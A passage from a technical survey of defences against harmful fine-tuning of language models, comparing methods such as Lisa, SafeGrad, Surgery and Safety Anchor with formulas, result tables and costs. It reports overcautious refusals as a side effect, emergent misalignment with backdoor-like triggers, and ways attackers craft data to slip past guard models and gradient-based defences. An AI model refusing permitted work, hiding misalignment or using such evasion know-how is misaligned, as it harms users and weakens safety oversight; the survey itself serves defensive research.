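The simplest restraint is to add safe examples to the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied how many a provider needs when nobody is attacking. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals, to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They then trained three models that had no safety training (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B). Even 100 safety examples made LLaMA 7B's answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Adding 2,000 hardly changed its score on BoolQ, a reading test (77.1%, against 77.2% with none).

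The main drawback was overcaution, which standard benchmarks did not detect. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. Models that had learned to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models that had learned to refuse requests phrased as instructions.

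Later papers call this method SafeInstr and test it on customer data that contains harmful examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) added 100 safety examples to 1,000 customer examples and trained Gemma-3-4B on them. The harmful score was 3.1 when 5% of the customer examples were harmful and 37.5 when 25% were. At 25%, the training data contained 250 harmful examples and only 100 safety examples.

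### Alternating, with a penalty on movement

In *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the provider alternates between training on the alignment dataset and training on the customer's data, with a number of steps on each. Alternating alone lowered the harmful score only slightly. With 10% harmful data, the score was 51.6 without a defence, 46.0 with 500 steps on each dataset, and 48.4 with 100 alignment steps for every 900 customer steps.

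The researchers noticed that the model moved a long way in each phase, and suspected that it was fitting one dataset at the expense of the other. Lisa therefore penalises the distance from the point where the phase began:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cust}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

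$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on the safe answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cust}}$ is the loss on the customer's data. Lisa takes 100 steps on the first problem and 900 on the second, rather than solving each exactly. The penalty adds $\rho(\theta-\theta_{\text{start}})$ to the gradient, which pulls each parameter back toward its value at the start of the phase, in proportion to how far it has moved.

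The penalty pulls the model toward its weights at the most recent switch between safety training and fine-tuning, so the model can still move far from its starting point over many cycles. Huang and colleagues also tested the penalty without the safety phases, which tied the model to its starting point throughout. On SST2, this version had an average harmful score of 32.5 and an accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 39.6 and 94.8% for the full method and 46.1 and 95.2% for alternating without a penalty. Tying the model to its starting point was therefore the safest of the three, but its accuracy was eight points below that of undefended training.

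All of these scores are high partly because the model scored about 34 even without harmful data. Hu and colleagues started from a much safer model. In their SST2 experiments, Lisa's harmful score rose from 14.5 to 39.1 as $p$ went from 0.05 to 0.2. At both ratios, its score was about a third below the undefended score. Hu and colleagues blame the lack of a way to give harmful examples less weight. These examples still have full weight in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cust}}$, so even a perfect solution to the combined problem would partly fit them. More safety data might compensate, but the provider doesn't know how much harmful data there is.

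Filtering out suspect examples before fine-tuning with Lisa gave a lower harmful score than either defence alone. Averaged over harmful ratios from 10% to 100%, the score was 39.9 with Lisa, 39.1 with a classifier that filtered the data, and 34.2 with both. The same classifier also graded the trained model's answers, so these results may overstate the filter's benefit.

A small distance doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting its distance from the original parameters. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Training on a harmless task moved the model by more than 2. A limit loose enough for that task would therefore also have allowed the harmful training.

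### Removing the part of the gradient that opposes safety

SafeGrad restricts the direction of the update instead of its distance. At each step, the provider computes one gradient from the customer's data, $g_{\text{cust}}$, and another from the alignment data, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would make the model less safe, so SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

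$$g'_{\text{cust}} = g_{\text{cust}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{cust}},\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

If the dot product is zero or positive, $g'_{\text{cust}}$ equals $g_{\text{cust}}$. Training then takes a step against $g'_{\text{cust}} + \rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$, with $\rho = 1$ by default.

Suppose the customer gradient is (−1, 2) and the safety gradient is (1, 0). Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of the safety gradient is 1, so SafeGrad subtracts −1 × (1, 0) from the customer gradient, which gives (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). The customer's data can no longer change the first parameter, but it can still change the second, which doesn't affect safety in this example. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, giving a final gradient of (1, 2).

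Simple mixing would add the original gradients to get (0, 2), which leaves the safety loss unchanged. If a larger share of harmful examples turned the customer gradient into (−3, 2), mixing would give (−2, 2), and a step against that gradient would make the model less safe. SafeGrad would still give (1, 2).

$g'_{\text{cust}}$ never opposes the safety gradient, so a small step of size $\eta$ lowers the safety loss by at least about $\eta\rho\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2$. This guarantee covers only the safety examples in the current batch, and it is only approximate because the experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient.

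The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's, measured on the alignment data. It provides much more information than a single correct refusal. With only 10 safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6 with this loss and 31.5 with the ordinary loss on safe answers. As in A-Reg, the divergence's gradient is zero at first, so SafeGrad acts only after the customer's data has changed the model's predictions on the provider's safety prompts.

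Yi and colleagues compared the methods on SST2 with Gemma-3-4B. The harmful scores were:

| Training | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended SFT | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Average accuracy was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% without a defence. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SafeGrad's average harmful scores were 2.9 and 5.8.

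The gradient conflict that SafeGrad corrects is surprisingly small. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.16, the projection leaves almost 99% of the customer gradient's length. This probably explains why accuracy barely falls, but it also means that the projection leaves most of a harmful gradient intact.

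### Holding internal quantities in place

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, restrain the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink value $\alpha_h$ of head $h$ is the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink. Surgery compares this value on harmful answers and on refusals to harmful prompts, and penalises heads for which it is higher on harmful answers:

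$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cust}} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max\{0,\ \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads. A head with sink values of 0.6 on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals adds 0.1 to the sum, while one with 0.4 and 0.5 adds nothing.

The evidence that these heads cause harmful behaviour is weak. When the harmful share of the training data rose from 0 to 50% with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only from 553 to 580. Liu and colleagues also disabled heads to test their effect. Their paper mostly reports that disabling the positive heads made the model safer, but one passage reports the opposite.

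Liu and colleagues tested Surgery by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with full fine-tuning and 5% to 20% harmful data. Harmful scores were 8.8 to 9.6 with Surgery and 21.0 to 28.0 without a defence. Surgery also helped on harmful requests from other sources, lowering the HarmBench score from 28.8 to 9.5. However, the harmful answers used by the defence came from the same collection as the attack data.

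SafeGrad scored 15.5 to 18.5 in these experiments, much worse than in its own paper. The experiments used a different classifier and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. SafeGrad scored 13.1 even on clean data, so harmful examples account for only a few points of its score. Tiansheng Huang co-wrote both *SafeGrad* and *Surgery*, which makes a deliberately unfair comparison less likely.

Safety Anchor holds the model's last internal state in place for a few harmful prompts. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this state with a fixed vector for the token. If the state stays the same, so do the probabilities. Before fine-tuning, the provider records the state $h_{\theta_0}(x_k)$ at the end of each of $K$ harmful prompts. It then trains with the loss

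$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cust}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x_k)-h_{\theta_0}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

With eight prompts and $\lambda = 50$, the average harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B over four tasks was 5.7, compared with 70.7 for undefended training and 52.5 for Lisa. A single prompt reduced the score on SST2 from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues found that the states for other harmful prompts lie closer to that of the chosen prompt than the states for benign prompts do, so anchoring one prompt seems to preserve the model's refusal of many others.

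The method worked much better when it held the state at the last layer, which gave a harmful score of 5.8, than at layer 30 of 32, which gave 55.9, presumably because the remaining layers could undo the restraint. It also worked against a backdoor, reducing the harmful score on prompts with the trigger from 65.7 to 4.7.

But the loss directly controls only the state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Like Constrained SFT, it may therefore protect less well when harmful text follows a harmless opening. It also has no direct effect on answers to innocent prompts, whose states lie far from the anchor.

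### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Restraints that need no detection should be most useful when the data contains nothing to detect. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

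The effect also occurs in newer and larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters all became less aligned after training on the same insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reproductions with other data, including bad medical advice, and cites a related case in which training on outdated bird names shifted a model's apparent identity.

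Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a fine-tuning service could use against emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The questions in the advice datasets are innocent and the faults in the answers are subtle, so a content filter might flag nothing.

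Some defences keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. One adds a constant penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's predictions on the customer's data. Another, LDIFS, penalises changes in the activations at every fifth layer.

Two other defences supply the bad behaviour during training, so that the model's weights need to change less to produce it. Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the model's activations, and the provider removes it when training ends. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to be evil and malicious in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation.

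The last approach, interleaving, adds ordinary safe conversations amounting to 5% of the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues improved it by choosing the conversations that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does:

$$s(d) = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}(d)-\ell_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\ell_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ stops very small denominators from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 2.0 and 1.0 scores about 1, and one that both kinds of model predict equally well scores 0. The highest-scoring answers included many refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

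The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to general questions that a language-model judge rated as misaligned but coherent:

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Undefended SFT | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
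| Random interleaving | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Selected interleaving | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected interleaving because it also lets the model learn the customer's narrow task. In these experiments, however, that task was to give bad advice. On medical questions, 52.4% of answers were misaligned with selected interleaving, compared with 51.7% without a defence, 35.8% with the KL penalty and 29.7% with the persona vector. A provider would hardly consider a model safe if it gave dangerous medical advice, even if its answers on other subjects were harmless.

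Mixing in good data may also hide broad misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they added a system prompt with an instruction to format answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% were misaligned. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove this behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues tested their models on the same eight general questions, in three formats each, so they could have missed a similar problem despite the low rates they found.

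### Which customer tasks pay for the restraint

Whether a restraint slows legitimate learning depends heavily on the task. The table compares task scores with and without each restraint. The figures for Lisa on AlpacaEval come from Hu and colleagues, and the rest come from the papers that proposed or compared the methods.

| Restraint | Task and model | Undefended | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
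| Lisa | GSM8K, Llama-2-7B | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| Lisa | GSM8K, OPT-2.7B | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Lisa | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 24.3 | 28.0 |
| Lisa | AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 41.4 |
| SafeGrad | AGNews, Gemma-3-4B | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| SafeGrad | GSM8K, Gemma-3-4B | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Surgery | AGNews, Llama-3-8B | 90.3 | 88.6 |
| Safety Anchor | AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| KL penalty | Altered arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 to 37.7 | 0 to 1.0 |
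| KL penalty | Questions in Faroese, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| Persona vector | GSM8K by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7 | 38.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues designed the altered arithmetic test to be difficult for restrained models. It changes the meanings of the arithmetic signs, so the right answer contradicts what the model already knows. With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing. Yet the same penalty didn't hurt performance on Faroese, where the model also started from 0%. The penalty may therefore interfere less with learning something new than with unlearning something the model is confident about. A customer with an unusual notation or coding convention could need the model to do the latter.

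The persona vector did no harm on these tasks in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model's score fell from 66.3% before any training to 38.3% at the end. This is probably because steering the model towards "evil" answers worsens the answers it learns from.

A stronger restraint also reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, Surgery's harmful score was only 1.5, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for undefended training at the same rate. Raising Safety Anchor's $\lambda$ from 50 to 200 lowered accuracy on SST2 from 94.2% to 92.9%. Accuracy doesn't measure the overcaution that Bianchi and colleagues found. The main results for SafeGrad, Surgery and Safety Anchor include no test of it, although all three push the model towards its original refusals.

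### Harmful data that does not oppose the safety gradient

None of the main experiments with these methods uses data chosen to avoid conflict with the safety gradient. Those by Bianchi and colleagues included no attacker. The tests of Lisa, SafeGrad, Surgery and Safety Anchor mix in ordinary harmful examples, and the only stealthier attack is the backdoor in the Safety Anchor experiments.

This gap matters most for SafeGrad. If the safety gradient is (1, 0), a customer gradient of (0, 2) is at right angles to it and passes through unchanged, whatever its effect on the model. Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that harmful updates of this kind may be easy to find. They fixed half of a rank-1 LoRA adapter at random values, which confined training to a small random set of directions. Harmful training still succeeded in every trial. A random direction in a space with so many dimensions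 is almost always nearly at right angles to any particular direction, including the safety gradient.

That experiment didn't include SafeGrad, which recalculates the safety gradient at every step. If the model began to comply with the provider's safety prompts, the conflict would probably reappear and SafeGrad would counteract it. An attacker would therefore need to cause harm that doesn't show up in the model's responses to those prompts. A backdoor might do this, because the prompts lack the trigger. Data that causes emergent misalignment might also do it, if it doesn't make the model comply with openly harmful requests.

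## Extra data, models and computation that the defences need

SafeGrad needs a set of safety prompts and the original model's predictions on them, and Surgery needs harmful answers as well. These requirements affect whether a provider can use a defence and how much each fine-tuning job costs. None of the defences adds anything to the final model the customer uses. About half need another model while they process the customer's data, and two change the earlier safety training.

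### What each defence needs

In the table, alignment data includes any prompts or safe answers that the provider must supply, and harmful data means examples of harmful answers. A forward pass computes a model's predictions for an example, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The table counts only the passes on the customer's examples that a defence adds to ordinary training. This section introduces two defences, Ref-Teacher, which relies on a separate safety-trained model, and gradient-based selection, which uses only the customer's data and the model in training.

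| Defence | Alignment data | Harmful data | Extra models | Added passes per example | Changes earlier training | Must know the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard-model or judge filter | No | No | Guard model or judge | 1 forward | No | No |
| SAFT | Part of 100 labelled examples | Part of 100 labelled examples | No | 1 forward | No | No |
| Two-sided gradient | 10 safe answers | 10 answers | No | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | No |
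| GradShield | 1 prompt and a safety test | No | No | 1 forward, 1 backward, then retraining | No | Yes |
| SEAL | Yes | No | Ranking model, temporary copies | A preliminary training run | No | No |
| LARF, DataShield | Yes | Yes | No | 1 forward | No | No |
| SimpleLoRIF | No | 43,469 answers | Small scoring model | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | No | No |
| BDS | 1,000 examples | No | No (small network optional) | 1 forward | No | No |
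| Antibody | 4,972 examples | 4,972 answers | No | 1 forward | Yes | No |
| A-Reg | Labelled prompts for one critic | No | Reference model, critic | 1 forward, plus the critic | No | No |
| Constrained SFT | No | No | Reference model | 1 forward | No | No |
| Scoring along the answer | No | No | Guard model, reference model | 1 forward, plus the guard model every 5 tokens | No | No |
| PACT | Harmful prompts | No | Reference model, base model | 2 forward | No | No |
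| TOSS | Good examples of ordinary tasks | Yes | Two reference models | 2 forward | No | No |
| Dual-Reference SFT | No | 2,500 answers | Two reference models | 2 forward | No | No |
| SafeInstr | 100 or more examples | No | No | None | No | No |
| Lisa | Yes | No | No | None | No | No |
| SafeGrad | Yes | No | Reference model | None | No | No |
| Surgery | Yes | Yes | No | None | No | No |
| Safety Anchor | 1 to 8 prompts | No | No | None | No | No |
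| KL penalty, LDIFS | No | No | Reference model | 1 forward | No | No |
| Persona vector | No | "Evil" answers | No | None | No | No |
| Inoculation prompting | No | No | No | None | No | No |
| Selected interleaving | Ordinary conversations | To train the misaligned models | Misaligned models, beforehand | None | No | No |
| Ref-Teacher | 5,000 refusals, 5,000 harmless examples | No | Teacher model | 1 forward | Yes | No |
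| Gradient-based selection | No | No | No | 1 forward, about 0.7 backward | No | No |

The defences that add no passes still need extra data and computation. SafeInstr, Lisa, SafeGrad, Surgery and Safety Anchor all process the provider's own examples during the customer's job.

GradShield is the only defence that needs a score on the customer's task, which it uses to check that it hasn't removed too much data. A provider could hold back some of the customer's examples for this, but an open-ended task such as writing advertisements has no simple measure of accuracy. SEAL instead needs a new ranking model for each dataset. Nguyen and colleagues point out that much of this work is wasted if a customer fine-tunes only once.

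### Three meanings of "no extra module"

A claim that a defence needs no extra module could refer to the finished model, the fine-tuning job (including screening the customer's data) or the whole process.

| Meaning | Defences that meet it |
|---|---|
| No extra model when the customer uses the finished model | All |
| No extra model during the fine-tuning job | SAFT, two-sided gradient, GradShield, LARF, DataShield, basic BDS, Antibody, SafeInstr, Lisa, Surgery, Safety Anchor, persona vector, inoculation prompting, selected interleaving, gradient-based selection |
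| No extra model or special safety training at any stage | The same defences except Antibody and selected interleaving |

Antibody needs no second model during fine-tuning, but it needs its own kind of safety training beforehand. A provider that has already finished safety training would have to redo it.

Constrained SFT, SafeGrad, the KL penalty and LDIFS use a reference model, but they don't always need a second model in memory. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a provider can get the reference model's predictions by running the model without its adapter, which only takes extra computation. With full fine-tuning, the provider has to keep a separate copy or compute and store the predictions it needs before training.

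Even the strictest meaning in the table allows safety data. A provider without such data can still use inoculation prompting or gradient-based selection. If it has a reference model, it can also use Constrained SFT, the KL penalty and LDIFS.

### Ref-Teacher: a separate model that filters and teaches

Most of the defences start from a safety-trained model and try to preserve its behaviour. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, propose starting from the base model instead, and teaching it safety and the customer's task together. They compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B, with 1,000 customer examples from GSM8K and a varying share of harmful data:

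| Training | HS, p = 0 | HS, p = 0.1 | HS, p = 0.3 | HS, p = 0.5 | Accuracy, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safety examples first, then customer data | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 43.4% |
| 10,000 safety examples first, then customer data | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 39.9% |
| 1,000 safety examples mixed with customer data | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 47.9% |

Mixing worked far better than ten times as much safety training beforehand. But the comparison changes both the starting point and whether the model saw safety examples during fine-tuning, which the models in the first two rows did not. SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the fine-tuning of a safety-trained model, had harmful scores of 6.4, 30.9 and 53.7 at the three harmful ratios above zero. The starting point may therefore matter too, unless SafeInstr got these scores because it used fewer safety examples.

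Ref-Teacher builds on this mixing by adding a teacher, which the provider trains once on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers. During this training, the provider calculates a refusal direction from the teacher's activations $f(x)$ at the end of each prompt:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{\text{harm}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{\text{ok}})$$

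The teacher's loss combines ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes harmful prompts towards this direction and harmless ones away from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big|1-\cos(f(x_i^{\text{harm}}),R)\big| + \big|1+\cos(f(x_i^{\text{ok}}),R)\big|\Big]$$

A harmful prompt with a cosine of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the sum, and a harmless prompt with a cosine of −0.4 adds 0.6. The activations change as the teacher learns, so the provider recalculates $R$ at regular intervals. It leaves out the penalty until it has a first estimate of $R$.

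The provider then freezes the teacher and fine-tunes the base model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\,\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) + \frac{\alpha T^2}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{T}(x_k)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta^{T}(x_k)\big)$$

The first part is the filter, which sets the weight $\omega_i$ to 0 if the cosine between a customer's prompt and $R$ exceeds a threshold, and to 1 otherwise. The second part trains the model to match the teacher's predictions on the $M$ safety examples, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the predictions spread probability over the possible tokens.

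Ham and colleagues report that this lowers harmful scores and improves accuracy, and argue that it does so by reducing conflicts between the gradients of the safety data and the customer's data. Their measurements make this explanation doubtful. With 10% harmful data, 36.8% of the gradients conflicted under plain mixing and about 4% when safety training came first, yet plain mixing was safer and more accurate.

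The filter reads only the prompt, so, like the critic in A-Reg, it would probably miss harmful answers to innocent questions. Starting from the base model could also be expensive for a commercial provider. The provider's finished model has learned much more than refusals since its initial training on text, and the customer's model would have to relearn those other skills.

### Gradient-based selection: only the customer's data

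The opposite approach comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They suspected that examples with large gradients undo safety training, because those are the examples on which the safety-trained model's predictions are furthest from the customer's answers. Their method works on one batch at a time:

1. The provider computes the loss on each example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean. About 68% remain.
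2. It computes the length of the gradient, $G_i = \|\nabla\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)\|$, for each remaining example.
3. It finds the median length and trains on the examples closest to it, usually 20% of the original batch.

Of the 32 examples in a batch, about 22 pass the first step and the model learns from about 6. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients instead was slightly safer but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

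Bach and colleagues trained three models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions and a reading test, one after another. The table gives the average attack success rate on AdvBench over the four stages:

| Model | All data | Random 20% | Gradient-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

On Llama, nearly half of the improvement comes from training on less data. On Qwen2.5-7B, most of it comes from which examples the method selects. Shrinking large gradients instead of dropping the examples reduced the rate on Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%, so the size of the training steps doesn't seem to be the main problem.

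Discarding 80% of the data did little harm to average task performance. The average score rose from 59.1% to 60.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 54.2% to 58.1% on Qwen3-4B, and barely changed on Llama. But the Qwen3-4B averages include how well the model retained earlier tasks. Immediately after GSM8K training, its accuracy on GSM8K was 69.9%, compared with 76.6% when it trained on all the data. Most customers of a fine-tuning service want one task done well, so that loss would matter more to them than the higher average.

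The examples with large gradients were mostly unremarkable. In a sample of 10,000 from Dolly, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with moderate gradients, and many were classification tasks. Bach and colleagues think the model tends to write longer answers, which makes these short ones improbable. But DataShield ranks classification among the safest kinds of Dolly data. The two methods would remove quite different examples from the same file, and both are reported to make models safer.

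Bach and colleagues used only benign data. Their method might drop ordinary harmful examples, since Nguyen and colleagues found that these have large gradients after standard safety training. But it always keeps the middle of the batch, so if most of the examples were harmful, it would probably train on some of them. The method is therefore promising for protecting careless customers whose data is harmless, but it has not been shown to work against harmful data.

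### Measured costs

The experiments used different hardware and models, so the relative costs are more informative than the absolute ones.

| Defence | Extra cost once per model | Extra cost per fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa | None | No extra time; 54 GB of GPU memory instead of 40 GB |
| Antibody | 4.8 hours | 77% more time; 43 GB instead of 40 GB |
| KL penalty | None | 42% more time |
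| Gradient-based selection | None | 50% more time |
| Dual-Reference SFT | 62 seconds on four GPUs | 52 seconds on four GPUs for about 8,000 examples |
| GradShield | None | A safety test; if the model fails, one epoch of scoring and a new training run |

Antibody lengthens safety training from 1.0 to 5.8 hours on one GPU, and each fine-tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. Nguyen and colleagues call the increase per job minimal in one place and particularly concerning in another. The second description seems more accurate for a service that runs many jobs, because after about 24 of them the total added fine-tuning time exceeds the one-time increase in safety training. Antibody also needs a fairly large alignment dataset. Its average harmful score on three tasks was 1.3 with 4,972 safety examples but 6.4 with 1,000.

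Gradient-based selection is slow, even though it discards most of the data, because it computes each candidate's gradient separately. It still seems a better use of time than the KL penalty, which in the same experiments lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 33.5%.

Hu and colleagues put GradShield's overhead at 25% for a job with four epochs, but this covers only the scoring. If the first model fails the safety test after its four epochs of training, the provider needs one more epoch for scoring and up to four for retraining. That brings the total to as much as about nine epochs, or 2.25 times the original job. They argue that attackers would pay for the extra computation themselves, which is true only if the provider charges for it. For an honest customer whose first model passes, the only extra computation is the safety test.

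### Whether a separate module is worth having

The best argument for a separate module is that the customer's data can't change it. A frozen guard model, critic or teacher scores an example the same way throughout training, whereas Antibody's weights can drift. A separate module is also easier to replace, because a provider that discovers a new kind of harmful data can retrain a small classifier without repeating its main model's safety training.

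The computation that modules need is generally a fairly weak reason not to use them. An and colleagues trained their misaligned reference model in about a minute, and the provider can reuse it for every customer who fine-tunes the same model. But some modules need much more computation. For example, a large judge that grades new answers throughout training could easily use more than the fine-tuning itself.

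Coverage is a more serious problem, because a module can miss kinds of harm absent from its own training data. Partly for a similar reason, Hu and colleagues designed BDS to need no harmful data. But defences without modules often have the same weakness. BDS lowered harmful scores much less on requests that didn't resemble its alignment data, and SafeGrad protects only the behaviour that its safety prompts measure.

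Defences that need neither modules nor safety data avoid this problem, but they can cause a larger loss of accuracy on the customer's task. In the experiments by Ham and colleagues, LDIFS reduced the average harmful score from 36.8 to 6.7, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.3% to 16.4%.

Attackers can also study a fixed module in advance. A provider can make this harder by training its own module and keeping it private, but an attacker might still build a similar one from public data.

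## Results when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results so far come from static attacks. A hostile customer can instead find out how the provider treats fine-tuning data and then look for examples that get past the defence and still do damage.

### Why static tests overstate safety

Let $T(D)$ be the model that a provider's defended training produces from the dataset $D$, $H$ its harmfulness, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all datasets that an attacker could upload. Against a hostile customer, the worst case matters:

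$$\max_{D\in\mathcal{A}} H(T(D)) \;\ge\; H(T(D_0))$$

A static test measures the harmful score on a single dataset, $D_0$, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If the score on $D_0$ is 1.2, the worst case could be 1.2 or 80. An adaptive test searches for a worse dataset, and finding one shows that the defence can fail. If the search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search.

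Research on image classifiers offers a precedent in its defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note that defences which had withstood standard attacks later failed against attacks adapted to them, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). Some of these defences had only hidden the gradient that standard attacks follow, so attackers who searched in another way still found images that fooled the classifier.

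Testing a defence on a new harmful dataset or a larger share of harmful examples is useful, but it isn't an adaptive test. Whether the same data counts as an adaptive attack depends on the defence. Qi and colleagues wrote their ten examples without explicitly harmful content partly to show that moderation tools would miss them. The same kind of data is a static attack on GradShield, because that defence came years later.

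### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker

The table compares static tests with tests that took some account of the defence. A dash means that none of the main tests did so. "Identity data" teaches the model a new identity that obeys every instruction.

| Defence | Static attacks | Result | Attack that took account of the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 filter | 10% harmful | HS 17.6 | Data tailored to the guard model | HS 31.3 |
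| Granite Guardian filter | All harmful | 43.6% unsafe | Misleading endings | 96.4% unsafe |
| SAFT | 10% to 30% harmful | HS 27.6 to 29.6 | – | – |
| GradShield | Two kinds of harmful data, identity data | ASR 1% to 6% | New openings | ASR 7% |
| BDS | 5% to 100% harmful, three sources, identity prompts | HS 0.8 to 1.9 | – | – |
| Antibody | 20% harmful, four tasks | HS 1.2 to 24.2 | – | – |
| A-Reg | All harmful | ASR 1.7% to 9.1% | – | – |
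| Constrained SFT | All harmful | 64.2% unsafe | Harmless-sounding openings | 94.2% unsafe |
| Scoring along the answer | All harmful | 27.9% unsafe | Misleading endings or harmless-sounding openings | 21.8% to 29.1% unsafe |
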